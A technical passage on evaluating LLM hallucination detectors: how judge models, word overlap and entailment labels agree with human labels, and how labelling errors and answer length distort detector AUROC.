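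Judges cost more than string comparison, so evaluators can save money by using them only where needed. In *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, answers that directly match a reference get credit immediately, and a judge grades only the rest. For every model, most answers still went to the judge. The researchers found that four answering models ranked in the same order under each of three judges, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. They add that establishing which judge is the most accurate would take human judgments.

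A judge also uses its own knowledge, which can help or hurt its grading. One of Kamalloo and colleagues' questions asks for a former name of Beijing. The reference is "Peking", and a model answered "Jicheng", which is also credible. Comparing the two words wouldn't show this, but a judge with some knowledge of Chinese history can accept the answer. That judge has gone beyond equivalence and checked a fact that the reference doesn't contain, because "Jicheng" and "Peking" are different names that both answer the question.

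Evaluators disagree about whether a judge should use its own knowledge. *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very large document collections, has its judge decide whether two answers match without trying to solve the problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) similarly tells human annotators not to use their own knowledge, and to count an answer as equivalent if it conveys the reference's meaning, even if it adds details. An annotator who followed that rule literally would accept Canberra with either founding date. A judge given Valjakka and colleagues' faithfulness prompt, which also forbids outside knowledge, should reject both dates. With their factual-correctness prompt, the judge should reject only 1813, provided it knows the right date.

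A judge that has never learned the fact, or has learned the same misconception as the generator, may approve a false detail. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 InstructGPT answers containing claims that annotators could not trace to any source. InstructGPT accepted 30 of these answers when used as the judge, while BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. Newer judges know more than these models did, but the generators now being tested make mistakes about more obscure things.

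Forbidding a judge from using outside knowledge doesn't stop its verdicts from depending on what it knows, because recognising a paraphrase takes knowledge. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compares a small judge, Qwen3 4B, with a version that has about 235 billion parameters. Their verdicts differed by only 1.4% on average, but where they differed, the small judge was usually stricter and rejected rewordings that weren't obvious.

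In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), the judge can return "uncertain" as well as "correct" and "wrong", and the scoring counts "uncertain" as not correct. The judge agreed with one author's reading on 120 of 124 answers, so this rule probably had little effect on the results there. But a hallucination evaluation that used the same rule would count some answers as the generator's errors only because the judge was uncertain. Sending the uncertain cases to a person would be safer.

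### Hard pairs

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted 493 answers that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. About half meant the same as the reference in different words. Another 20.6% were for questions that call for a list or have many possible answers, 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference, and 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references. A perfect test of equivalence would settle only the first group, because the others need a decision about what the question requires.

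Whether two short answers mean the same can depend on the question. For "Burma" and "Myanmar", ROUGE-L gives zero, BERTScore should give a fairly high score (though perhaps also to "Thailand"), and an entailment model or a judge will accept the pair if it has learned that both names belong to one country. Accepting the pair is right for the question "Which country is Mandalay in?" But if the question is what the country's official English name was before 1989, the reference is "Burma" and "Myanmar" is wrong.

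Bulian and colleagues found that, in ordinary test questions, whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. "Secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are equally good answers to a question about which types of teachers are retiring the most, because the question already includes the word "teachers". If the question were about schools, the two answers would differ. BEM's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.7% when it received the question along with the two answers. Equivalence can also depend on the date. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" were the same answer to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022.

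Hiding the question from the judge, as *SAGE-QA* (2026) does, is therefore risky. This method for scoring answers to SQuAD questions gives its judge only the references and the answer. The judge scores the answer against each reference separately from 0 to 1, and the program keeps the highest score. Hiding the question has the advantage of preventing the judge from answering it from memory, but it also prevents the judge from detecting that "teachers" was superfluous.

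The next pair is "1912" and "the early twentieth century". ROUGE-L again gives zero. If the question is when the *Titanic* sank and the reference is "1912", the reference entails the vague answer, but not vice versa. The vague answer fails a test of answer equivalence because it leaves out the year. It passes a test of factual correctness, and SimpleQA's rules would grade it "not attempted". Kamalloo and colleagues were lenient and counted "1524" and "the 16th century" as a match. If the question is only whether the ship sank before the Second World War, the difference shouldn't matter, because both answers settle it.

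If we swap the two answers so that the reference is "the early twentieth century", "1912" entails it, but so does "1913". A vague reference doesn't distinguish a correct specific answer from an incorrect one, so the label again depends on outside evidence.

Lists are even harder to compare, because word overlap can score an incomplete list above a complete one. Suppose the question asks for the Benelux countries and the reference is "Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg". The partial answer "Belgium and Luxembourg" shares three words in order with the reference and has a ROUGE-L score of 6/8, or 0.75. The complete answer "Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands" also shares only three words in the same order, but it is longer, so it scores 6/10, or 0.60.

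How an entailment model classifies the partial list depends on how the evaluator phrases it as a statement. "Belgium and Luxembourg are Benelux countries" follows from the reference, while "The Benelux countries are Belgium and Luxembourg" contradicts the reference if the list is read as complete. The evaluator can decide which reading is fair only by looking at the question, because "Belgium" alone fully answers a request for one Benelux country.

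Even a judge that takes the question into account needs a rule for omissions, and these rules vary widely across recent prompts. *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, tells judges to reject any response that omits required information. *Setoka* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, gives partially correct answers that lack important details a score of 0.3 to 0.6. *SAGE-QA* gives 0.80 to 0.94 to answers with substantial overlap and a meaningful omission or addition. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted an answer to a list question if it matched at least one of the stored answers.

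Testing a hallucination detector requires yes-or-no labels, so an evaluator who starts from graded scores has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, "Belgium and Luxembourg" would probably count as hallucinated on *Setoka*'s scale but not on *SAGE-QA*'s. Under factual correctness, the answer counts as hallucinated only if it presents those two countries as the complete list.

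## How closely automatic labels agree with human ones

Word overlap, embeddings, entailment models and model judges often label the same answer differently, so researchers compare their labels with human ones. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did this for hallucination. Their annotators used different criteria, so a method that agrees well with people in one study may not suit the task in another.

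### A judge against word overlap

For *The Illusion of Progress*, three unpaid volunteers labelled 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open. They were recruited among friends and acquaintances and followed written guidelines. Their kappa was 0.799 (presumably averaged over pairs, since Cohen's kappa compares two labellers at a time). The researchers then compared the human consensus with ROUGE-L, at the usual threshold of 0.3, and with the judgements of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

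| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The paper doesn't define "agreement", but the values match Cohen's kappa. One set of counts reproduces the whole table. In it, people marked 70 of the 200 answers as hallucinated, and each method caught 67 of them. The judge wrongly flagged 24 other answers, and ROUGE-L wrongly flagged 100. ROUGE-L therefore agreed with people on only 97 answers, or 48.5%, compared with the 40% expected by chance.

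ROUGE-L missed three hallucinated answers, as many as the judge did, but people had accepted 100 of the 167 answers it flagged. The paper's table and abstract show low precision and few missed hallucinations, but in discussing these results the researchers credit ROUGE with high precision and fault it for missing hallucinations.

The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge conflict, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary answers. An appendix suggests that the sample contains only such answers. That can't be right, because exactly one method would then have caught each hallucinated answer, and the two recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.91. The main text describes a balanced sample, which fits the counts. That sample is still unrepresentative, since the judge accepted 54.5% of its 200 answers but no more than 39.0% of Mistral's answers to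 the full question set.

The sample is better suited to showing whether people side with the judge or with ROUGE-L when the two conflict. The counts imply that people sided with the judge in at least 79% of conflicts, though they don't give the exact number of conflicts. This is strong evidence for preferring this judge to ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3. The judge's labels are still not equivalent to human ones. They included 24 false alarms and three misses, which resulted in a hallucination rate of 45.5%, compared with 35% from human labels.

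### Comparing many metrics

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested more label sources on about 30,000 existing responses. Besides a judge, they used

- UniEval's consistency score, from a model trained to rate factual agreement between texts;
- a version of BERTScore that compares the response with its source;
- Q², which generates questions from the response and checks whether the source gives the same answers;
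- Critic, an entailment-style classifier trained on dialogue;
- an ensemble that combines all of these with the judge.

The paper calls its judge GPT-4, but the model was again GPT-4o-mini. This judge had the best average score, and the paper concludes that it was the only metric to agree consistently with human judgment.

The main comparison uses two statistics because the judge and Critic return yes or no while the other metrics return graded scores. It reports weighted F1 for the judge and Critic, which is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound responses, weighted by class size. For the other metrics it reports the area under a precision-recall curve. The two statistics aren't on the same scale, but an appendix gives weighted F1 for every metric. The averages are 0.74 for the judge, 0.73 for the ensemble, 0.67 for Critic, 0.66 for BERTScore, 0.57 for Q² and 0.54 for UniEval.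 The judge's average is only slightly higher than the ensemble's, but its scores varied less across the five test sets, ranging from 0.66 to 0.84 compared with 0.45 to 0.87 for the ensemble.

A metric can also score well on weighted F1 without distinguishing faithful text from hallucinated text at all. Three of the test sets come from Begin, a collection of dialogues in which a model replies using a supplied text and people have marked whether each reply is faithful to it. In the CMU-DoG part, about 83% of the 2,950 replies are hallucinated. At its best threshold, UniEval flagged all but one of the 2,950 and scored 0.75. Its kappa is practically zero, because flagging everything agrees with people's labels only as often as expected by chance.

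The published scores and label counts are detailed enough to work out approximate kappas, given here in brackets after weighted F1:

| Label source | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.84 (0.5) | 0.71 (0.3) | 0.77 (0.5) |
| Critic | 0.77 (0.1) | 0.74 (0.0) | 0.83 (0.7) |
| UniEval consistency | 0.75 (0.0) | 0.74 (0.0) | 0.47 (0.0) |

The judge ranks last on TopicalChat by weighted F1, behind a metric that flagged 3,804 of 3,805 replies, but first by kappa. It is also the only one of the three that does clearly better than chance on every set when measured by kappa. Kappa therefore supports Kulkarni and colleagues' conclusion better than weighted F1, the statistic they chose. But kappas of 0.3 to 0.5 are still far below the agreement among the Wrocław annotators.

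The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. Their Spearman correlations, which compare how two metrics rank the same responses, were mostly weak or absent. On the Begin dialogues, UniEval's correlation with the judge was moderately negative, so responses that one ranked higher tended to rank lower with the other. Metrics that correlate this weakly can't all be good measures of the same thing, and a paper that reports only one of them may reach the opposite conclusion from the one it would reach with another.

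This study is less informative about current open question answering. Begin's replies come from GPT-2, T5 and other models of that period. The judge was prompted to check consistency with the supplied text, so the results concern faithfulness. The other two test sets come from HaluEval, which pairs stored correct responses with false ones that ChatGPT wrote deliberately. Their labels appear to follow from how the responses were made rather than from human review.

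### Changing the judge's criterion

Valjakka and colleagues used newer judges and tested how much the stated criterion matters. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered the same 300 questions, drawn about equally from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. An annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, and seven models also judged them.

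One prompt included the faithfulness criterion and an instruction not to use outside knowledge. The other included the factual-correctness criterion and a warning that the reference does not contradict a detail merely by omitting it. The table gives each judge's kappa with the annotator, first under the faithfulness prompt and then under the factual-correctness prompt.

| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
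|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

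Agreement rose in 19 of the 21 combinations. The most extreme case is GPT-5.4 on Mistral's answers, where the faithfulness prompt gave a kappa of 0.021. The annotator had marked 153 of the 300 answers as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 caught all 153 but also raised 144 false alarms, so it flagged 297 answers and accepted three. The two labellers agreed on 153 + 3 = 156 answers, so

p_o = 156/300 = 0.520

p_e = (153/300)(297/300) + (147/300)(3/300) = 0.510

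kappa = (0.520 − 0.510)/(1 − 0.510) ≈ 0.02.

Kappa is 0.021 when p_e is not rounded. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the same model judging the same answers wrongly flagged 40 answers as hallucinated and missed 17 that were. Observed agreement rose to 81% and kappa to 0.619.

The human labels can't show whether GPT-5.4 is a good or poor judge of faithfulness, because the annotator was applying a different criterion. GPT-5.4 was prompted to flag anything in an answer that the reference didn't support, and nearly every answer contained something like that because Mistral's answers were long and the references short. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a comparison with human faithfulness labels to later work.

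Claude Opus 4.7's labels barely changed between prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 54.3% of Mistral's answers, close to the annotator's 51.0%, while GPT-5.4 flagged 99.0%. Opus apparently accepted true additions even though the prompt told it to flag any unsupported claim. This helps an evaluator who wants to measure factual correctness but has written a careless prompt, though an evaluator measuring faithfulness would miss additions that should be flagged. The experiment doesn't show why the two models responded so differently to the prompt, but it does show that a judge that agrees well with people on one criterion may not be following its instructions.

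The smallest judges missed many hallucinations. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B flagged only 38 of Mistral's 300 answers and missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated ones. Yet it and the other six judges had all passed a preliminary check of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and one with a false addition. Success on a few clear examples therefore shows only that a judge can apply the rule when the facts are easy.

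### Criterion or prompt format

The two prompts in this comparison differ in structure as well as criterion. The faithfulness prompt is a short definition, while the factual-correctness prompt adds numbered rules and a decision tree. GPT-5-mini might have improved simply because the second prompt included step-by-step instructions.

To separate these explanations, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts, giving these kappas:

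| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the judge's criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.305 with short prompts and 0.434 with structured ones. Adding structure to the factual-correctness prompt raised kappa by only 0.025 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.053). Kappa fell by 0.104 when structure was added to the faithfulness prompt, perhaps because clearer rules made the judge apply that unwanted criterion more strictly. An extended factual-correctness prompt, with extra rules for references such as "unknown", also brought no consistent gain in the main experiment.

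The short factual-correctness prompt states its criterion in two sentences, so fixing the criterion takes an evaluator almost no effort. The control doesn't completely isolate the wording of the definition, since only the faithfulness prompts forbid outside knowledge. But that difference is part of the criterion, because checking added details requires outside knowledge. A separate experiment, in which the researchers removed added details from answers, also suggests that elaboration is a major cause of the false alarms.

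The control also shows how much judges vary from run to run. It repeated the original factual-correctness prompt on the same Llama answers, and GPT-5-mini's kappa rose from 0.756 to 0.811. That increase of 0.055 is larger than most differences between the leading judges, so their ranking in a single run means little. The increase is still far too small to explain the effect of changing the criterion.

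### Baselines without a judge

Valjakka and colleagues also tested ROUGE-L, BERTScore and an entailment model against the same human labels. They chose the thresholds for ROUGE-L and BERTScore by cross-validation, which means fitting a threshold on two-thirds of the answers and applying it to the remaining third, so that every answer gets a label from a threshold it didn't help to choose. Adding up the published errors over all three generators gives:

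| Label source | False alarms | Misses | Wrong labels out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 54 | 58 | 112 (12%) |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 76 | 47 | 123 (14%) |
| ROUGE-L, fitted threshold | 63 | 195 | 258 (29%) |
| BERTScore, fitted threshold | 146 | 123 | 269 (30%) |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 | 385 (43%) |
| Entailment, threshold 0.5 | 468 | 6 | 474 (53%) |

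ROUGE-L and BERTScore made about twice as many errors as the two large judges did when given a suitable prompt. Kappas for ROUGE-L and BERTScore ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, depending on the generator. Two other similarity measures, METEOR and BARTScore, did no better.

The entailment model at its standard threshold made more errors than the 401 that would result from calling every answer sound. Its pattern of errors resembles that of GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt, as one would expect if both applied the faithfulness criterion literally to answers full of extra detail. Its kappa did not exceed 0.40 at any threshold. These results cover only T5-11B with the reference as premise, and other entailment models or rules could do better.

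Whether ROUGE-L produces more false alarms or more misses depends on its threshold. On the 200 Wrocław answers, with a threshold of 0.3, it produced 100 false alarms and three misses because it rejected many correct answers for their length. Here the fitted thresholds were much lower (around 0.03 to 0.07), and it produced three times as many misses as false alarms because it accepted wrong answers that shared a common word or two with the reference. At 0.03, it missed 83 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers. Fitting a lower threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and doesn't make ROUGE-L any better at recognising a false claim.

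The threshold of 0.3 still causes avoidable disagreement. *The Illusion of Progress* also compares several metrics with its judge's labels on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, measuring how well their raw scores rank the answers. ROUGE-L had an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.825 for Mistral's, ahead of BERTScore's 0.769 and 0.730. So the raw scores contain useful information, at least about this judge's labels, and a fixed threshold discards some of it. Agreement also improves when answers are short. ROUGE-L's F1 against the judge's labels rose from 0.757 to 0.820 after the researchers gave Mistral five examples of brief answers to imitate. An evaluator who has to use word overlap should therefore ask for short answers and fit the threshold to human labels.

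### Comparing judges with a second person

People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so a kappa of 1 is an unrealistic target. The two annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.808 on the 300 answers that both labelled (95% interval 0.729 to 0.879, estimated by resampling the questions). The researchers conclude that every automatic method agrees with a human substantially less than two humans agree with each other.

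This claim is too strong for the best judges. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.76 to 0.78 on Llama's and Gemma's answers, well inside the interval for agreement between two people. On Mistral's answers, the best score with that prompt was 0.706, from Opus. The human figure pools all three generators, so a fair comparison should too. Pooling the published counts gives 0.75 for Opus, 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.72 for GPT-5-mini (0.74 in its second run). Opus falls inside the human interval, and the other two are close to its lower end.

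The gap depends largely on the length of the answers. The researchers capped answers at 96 or 128 tokens, depending on the generator, and 258 of the 900 reached the limit and broke off mid-text. Kappas with the first annotator on complete and cut-off answers were:

| Second labeller | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
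| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On complete answers, the data show no clear difference between these judges and a second person. On cut-off answers, the judges fall well short of a second person, which supports the researchers' claim for part of the data. The missing endings are probably not the main reason, because the three judges disagreed with the annotator almost as often on long complete answers (18–19% of those with at least 96 tokens) as on cut-off answers (20–23%). On complete answers with at most 32 tokens, they disagreed on 4–5%.

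Longer answers contain more claims, and any one of them can decide the label. If a judge had a 3% chance of misjudging each claim, it would misjudge at least one in 26% of ten-claim answers. The type of question may also contribute, since 192 of the 258 cut-off answers were to TruthfulQA questions. The two people also agreed least on that set, with a kappa of 0.690, compared with 0.832 on HotpotQA.

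These results do not show that the best judges are as good as people. The human figures are imprecise because the second annotator labelled only 87 of the cut-off answers and 213 of the complete ones. A better test would compare the judge and the second annotator on the same 300 answers. It would also help to have a group of people settle the disputed labels. The first annotator's labels were always treated as correct, so a judge that labelled an answer correctly would have been marked wrong if that annotator had mislabelled it.

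### Whether judges share the generator's mistakes

An automatic judge can agree with human labels overall and still mislabel answers that contain errors it shares with the generator. These are the answers for which a detector most needs correct labels. The risk seems greatest when a model judges its own answers or those of a closely related model.

Valjakka and colleagues' data allow a small check because Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B each served as both generator and judge. Qwen2.5-7B is a useful comparison because it is similar in size but generated none of the answers. The table gives the share of hallucinated answers that each judge missed under the factual-correctness prompt.

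| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 51% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 33% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 31% | 34% |

The miss rates show no sign that Gemma or Llama favours its own answers, but they are weak evidence. If Gemma were especially lenient towards itself, the gap between its miss rate and Qwen's should be widest on Gemma's own answers. Gemma's rate was higher by about three percentage points there and by six on Mistral's answers. Llama missed far more than Qwen on every model's answers, and that gap was also widest on Mistral's. The figures cover only two small models, each with fewer than 140 hallucinated answers of its own, and the researchers do not treat them as proof that self-judging is unbiased. If the annotators used AI fact-checking, it could also have carried some of the models' mistakes into the human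 labels and hidden them.

There is better evidence that different judges make the same errors. With the factual-correctness prompt, the judges from OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed with the annotator on about 14% of answers on average. If two such judges erred independently, they would agree with each other on 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of answers, a kappa of about 0.52 when half the answers are hallucinated. The actual kappas between these judges averaged 0.781, and the lowest was 0.719, so the judges must often disagree with the annotator on the same answers.

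This could happen because the judges learned the same falsehoods, because the annotator made mistakes, or because the answers are hard for everyone to judge. To find out which, people would have to re-examine the answers on which several judges agree with one another but not with the annotator. Until someone does that, an evaluator shouldn't substitute agreement between judges for a human check. A majority vote among the judges will also remove fewer errors than it would if they erred independently.

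## How wrong labels change detector scores

Even the best judge in the previous comparison disagreed with the human annotator on about one answer in eight. Such labeling errors make a detector look weaker than it is if they are unrelated to its scores. But if they depend on something that also affects the scores, such as answer length, they can make a useless detector look good.

### Errors unrelated to the detector

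Suppose that a share p of the "hallucinated" labels are right, and a share q of the "sound" labels. Let A be the detector's true AUROC. Assume that the label errors are unrelated to the detector's score once the truth is fixed. That is, truly sound answers with a wrong label have the same range of scores as other truly sound answers, and likewise for hallucinated ones. A random pair of one answer labelled hallucinated and one labelled sound then falls into one of three cases:

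- Both labels are right, with probability pq. The detector ranks the pair correctly with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The pair is the wrong way round, so the detector appears to be right with probability 1 − A.
- One label is wrong, with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Both answers are then really hallucinated or both really sound, so the detector appears to be right half the time.

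Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = pqA + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − A) + ½[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

= 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p + q − 1).

If the true AUROC is 0.75, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.675. The factor p + q − 1, which is 0.7 here, is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels assigned at random. It is 0.68 for the GPT-5-nano labels in the first section's table of counts.

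Because the factor is the same for every detector, unrelated errors don't change which detector scores best, provided the factor is positive and the sample is large. But they shrink the differences between detectors, so it takes more answers to establish them. With a factor of 0.7, a true difference of 0.05 becomes 0.035.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, a 2025 paper mainly from Apple, derives an equivalent formula in its appendix. The main text describes AUROC under unrelated errors as noisy but unbiased. The ranking of detectors is unbiased, but the formula shows that the AUROC values move towards 0.5.

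*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the measured AUROC as A(1 − 2e) + e when each label flips with the same probability e. This simpler formula agrees with the one above only if half the answers are hallucinated. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and 10% of the labels flip. Of the 180 answers now labelled hallucinated, 90 are sound, so p is 0.5 and the factor is about 0.49, compared with 0.8 in the simpler formula. A true AUROC of 0.75 then becomes 0.62, whereas the simpler formula gives 0.70.

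### Errors related to the detector

Unrelated errors can't push a good detector's AUROC above its true value. For that, the errors have to vary with the detector's scores.

Suppose a test set has 100 answers, with 25 in each combination of long or short and hallucinated or sound. A detector that uses only length, and scores long answers higher, has a true AUROC of 0.5 because long and short answers are hallucinated equally often. If the label source labels every short answer correctly but every long answer as hallucinated, the "hallucinated" group contains 50 long and 25 short answers, and the "sound" group contains 25 short ones. According to these labels, the detector ranks two-thirds of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so its measured AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83. A detector that scored short answers higher would fall from 0.5 to 0.17 on the same labels.

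*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* calls this a mutual bias and concludes from a formal result that the measured AUROC will be higher than the true one if a label source is more likely to pass a wrong answer when the detector's score is low. This doesn't quite follow, because label errors still pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. In the example with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, suppose the correlation raises the detector's apparent success by 0.05 in every case. The measured AUROC rises from 0.675 to 0.725, which is still below the true 0.75. Correlated errors of this kind always produce a higher measured AUROC than unrelated errors would, but it exceeds the true AUROC only if the correlation is strong enough. The paper's main warning still holds, because the size of the effect differs between detectors and can therefore change their ranking.

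Researchers can also make a detector look better by choosing which label source to use. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable label source for each of 14 detectors in turn, and counted how often the detector came in the top three on question answering. Perplexity did so 44% of the time, compared with 13% under an average of several judges. The share rose from 13% to 50% for the least probable token in an answer, another simple detector, and from 31% to 56% for answer length. Researchers can produce the same effect unintentionally by trying two or three common labelling rules and keeping the one that "works".

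### Re-scoring six detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much the label source matters for existing detectors. The Wrocław team scored six of them on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. They used ROUGE-L labels with a threshold of 0.3, then labels from GPT-4o-mini, the judge that their human annotators had mostly sided with. Perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore were among the six. The others were

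- length-normalised entropy, which averages the per-token improbability of several sampled answers;
- LogDet, which measures the volume that one answer's hidden states occupy, using the determinant of their covariance matrix;
- eRank, the team's own adaptation of a measure called effective rank, which estimates how many directions the hidden states spread over.

The table gives each detector's AUROC under ROUGE-L labels and then under the judge's labels, averaged over the three question sets. The generators' prompts included no example answers.

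| Detector | Llama's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 |

AUROC fell in 28 of the 36 individual comparisons. Under ROUGE-L labels, the best detector was eRank on Llama's answers and EigenScore on Mistral's, but under the judge's labels it was semantic entropy on both. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, eRank reached 0.925 under ROUGE-L labels and 0.678 under the judge's. The researchers cite this drop as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people developing a new method.

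The largest drop was perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 on the same answers, given in the first section. The paper gets its headline figure of 45.9% by dividing the difference, 0.268, by the lower score. Dividing by the original (ROUGE) score, as readers would expect, gives a drop of 31.5%. Another table does divide by the ROUGE score, so eRank's average drop on Llama's answers appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another.

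Label errors unrelated to the detector's scores can't explain a gap this large. The judge marked 61.0% of these answers as hallucinated, and ROUGE-L marked 92.2%. If the judge's labels are all correct, at most 61.0/92.2, or 66%, of ROUGE-L's "hallucinated" labels can be right. Even if every "sound" label is right, the factor p + q − 1 is at most 0.66. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.584 would then get at most 0.556 under ROUGE-L labels, but perplexity got 0.852.

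Most of the exceptions come from Llama's answers. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 under the judge's labels, and perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789. Length-normalised entropy rose on all three question sets. These gains would be expected if ROUGE-L's errors on Llama's answers were mostly unrelated to those detectors' scores, though the data can't rule out errors that worked against the detectors. Overall, ROUGE-L inflated some detectors' scores and deflated others', by amounts that depended on the generator.

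Showing the generator five examples of brief answers narrowed the differences. The average absolute gap between the two AUROCs fell from 0.053 to 0.018 on Llama's answers and from 0.122 to 0.082 on Mistral's. Examples make the answers look more like the references, so fewer correct ones fail the overlap test. The share of Mistral's NQ-Open answers that ROUGE-L accepted rose from 7.8% to 20.9%, while the share the judge accepted changed little, from 39.0% to 35.8%. Even with the examples, eRank still averaged 0.830 on Mistral's answers under ROUGE-L labels and 0.697 under the judge's, and the gap for length-normalised entropy grew.

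### Answer length as a shared cause

Length is the obvious candidate for the link between ROUGE-L's errors and the detectors. An answer's ROUGE-L score drops as it grows longer than its reference, and the Wrocław team found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were right. Many detectors also give long answers higher scores. These are the correlations between score and length:

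| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| eRank | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 |
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| LogDet | −0.185 | 0.311 |

eRank probably correlates with answer length partly because the hidden states of a five-token answer can't spread over more than five directions. The probability of a whole answer also depends on length, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. A detector that treats improbable answers as suspect will therefore tend to flag long ones. Perplexity averages over tokens to avoid this.

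The explanation fits EigenScore and eRank well, since both correlate strongly with answer length and drop sharply under the judge's labels. It fits the main case, perplexity on Mistral's answers, less well. The correlation of −0.423 indicates that longer answers have lower perplexity, so ROUGE-L's bias against long answers should have reduced perplexity's AUROC.

One possible reason is that the researchers reversed a detector's scores wherever this raised the AUROC. They don't say so, but none of the 108 AUROCs in their full results without examples is below 0.5, although 12 are between 0.50 and 0.52. Without reversal, some results that close to chance should have fallen below 0.5. If perplexity was reversed here, its AUROC in the usual direction was 0.148, and the published 0.852 shows only that the labels follow length. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by fixing each detector's direction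 before seeing any labels.

A repetition experiment in the same paper shows how closely ROUGE-L labels can follow answer length. The researchers duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, and measured AUROC again. On NQ-Open it rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. They don't name the detector, but the starting values match perplexity's on two of the three question sets. When the reference is one word, an answer can pass only if it has five words or fewer. After four repetitions, only answers that began as a single word can meet that limit, so the labels are then close to a test of length.

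*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* found the same pattern in a wider comparison of eight detectors, four generators, four question sets and seven label sources. Baselines that used only the answer's length did well when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when judges supplied the labels. The researchers also had four people label each of 450 answers for equivalence to the reference. The judges agreed best with the human labels, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that uses recall alone. Recall ignores the answer's length, but a generator can pass by listing many candidates if one of them is right.

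### What length baselines prove

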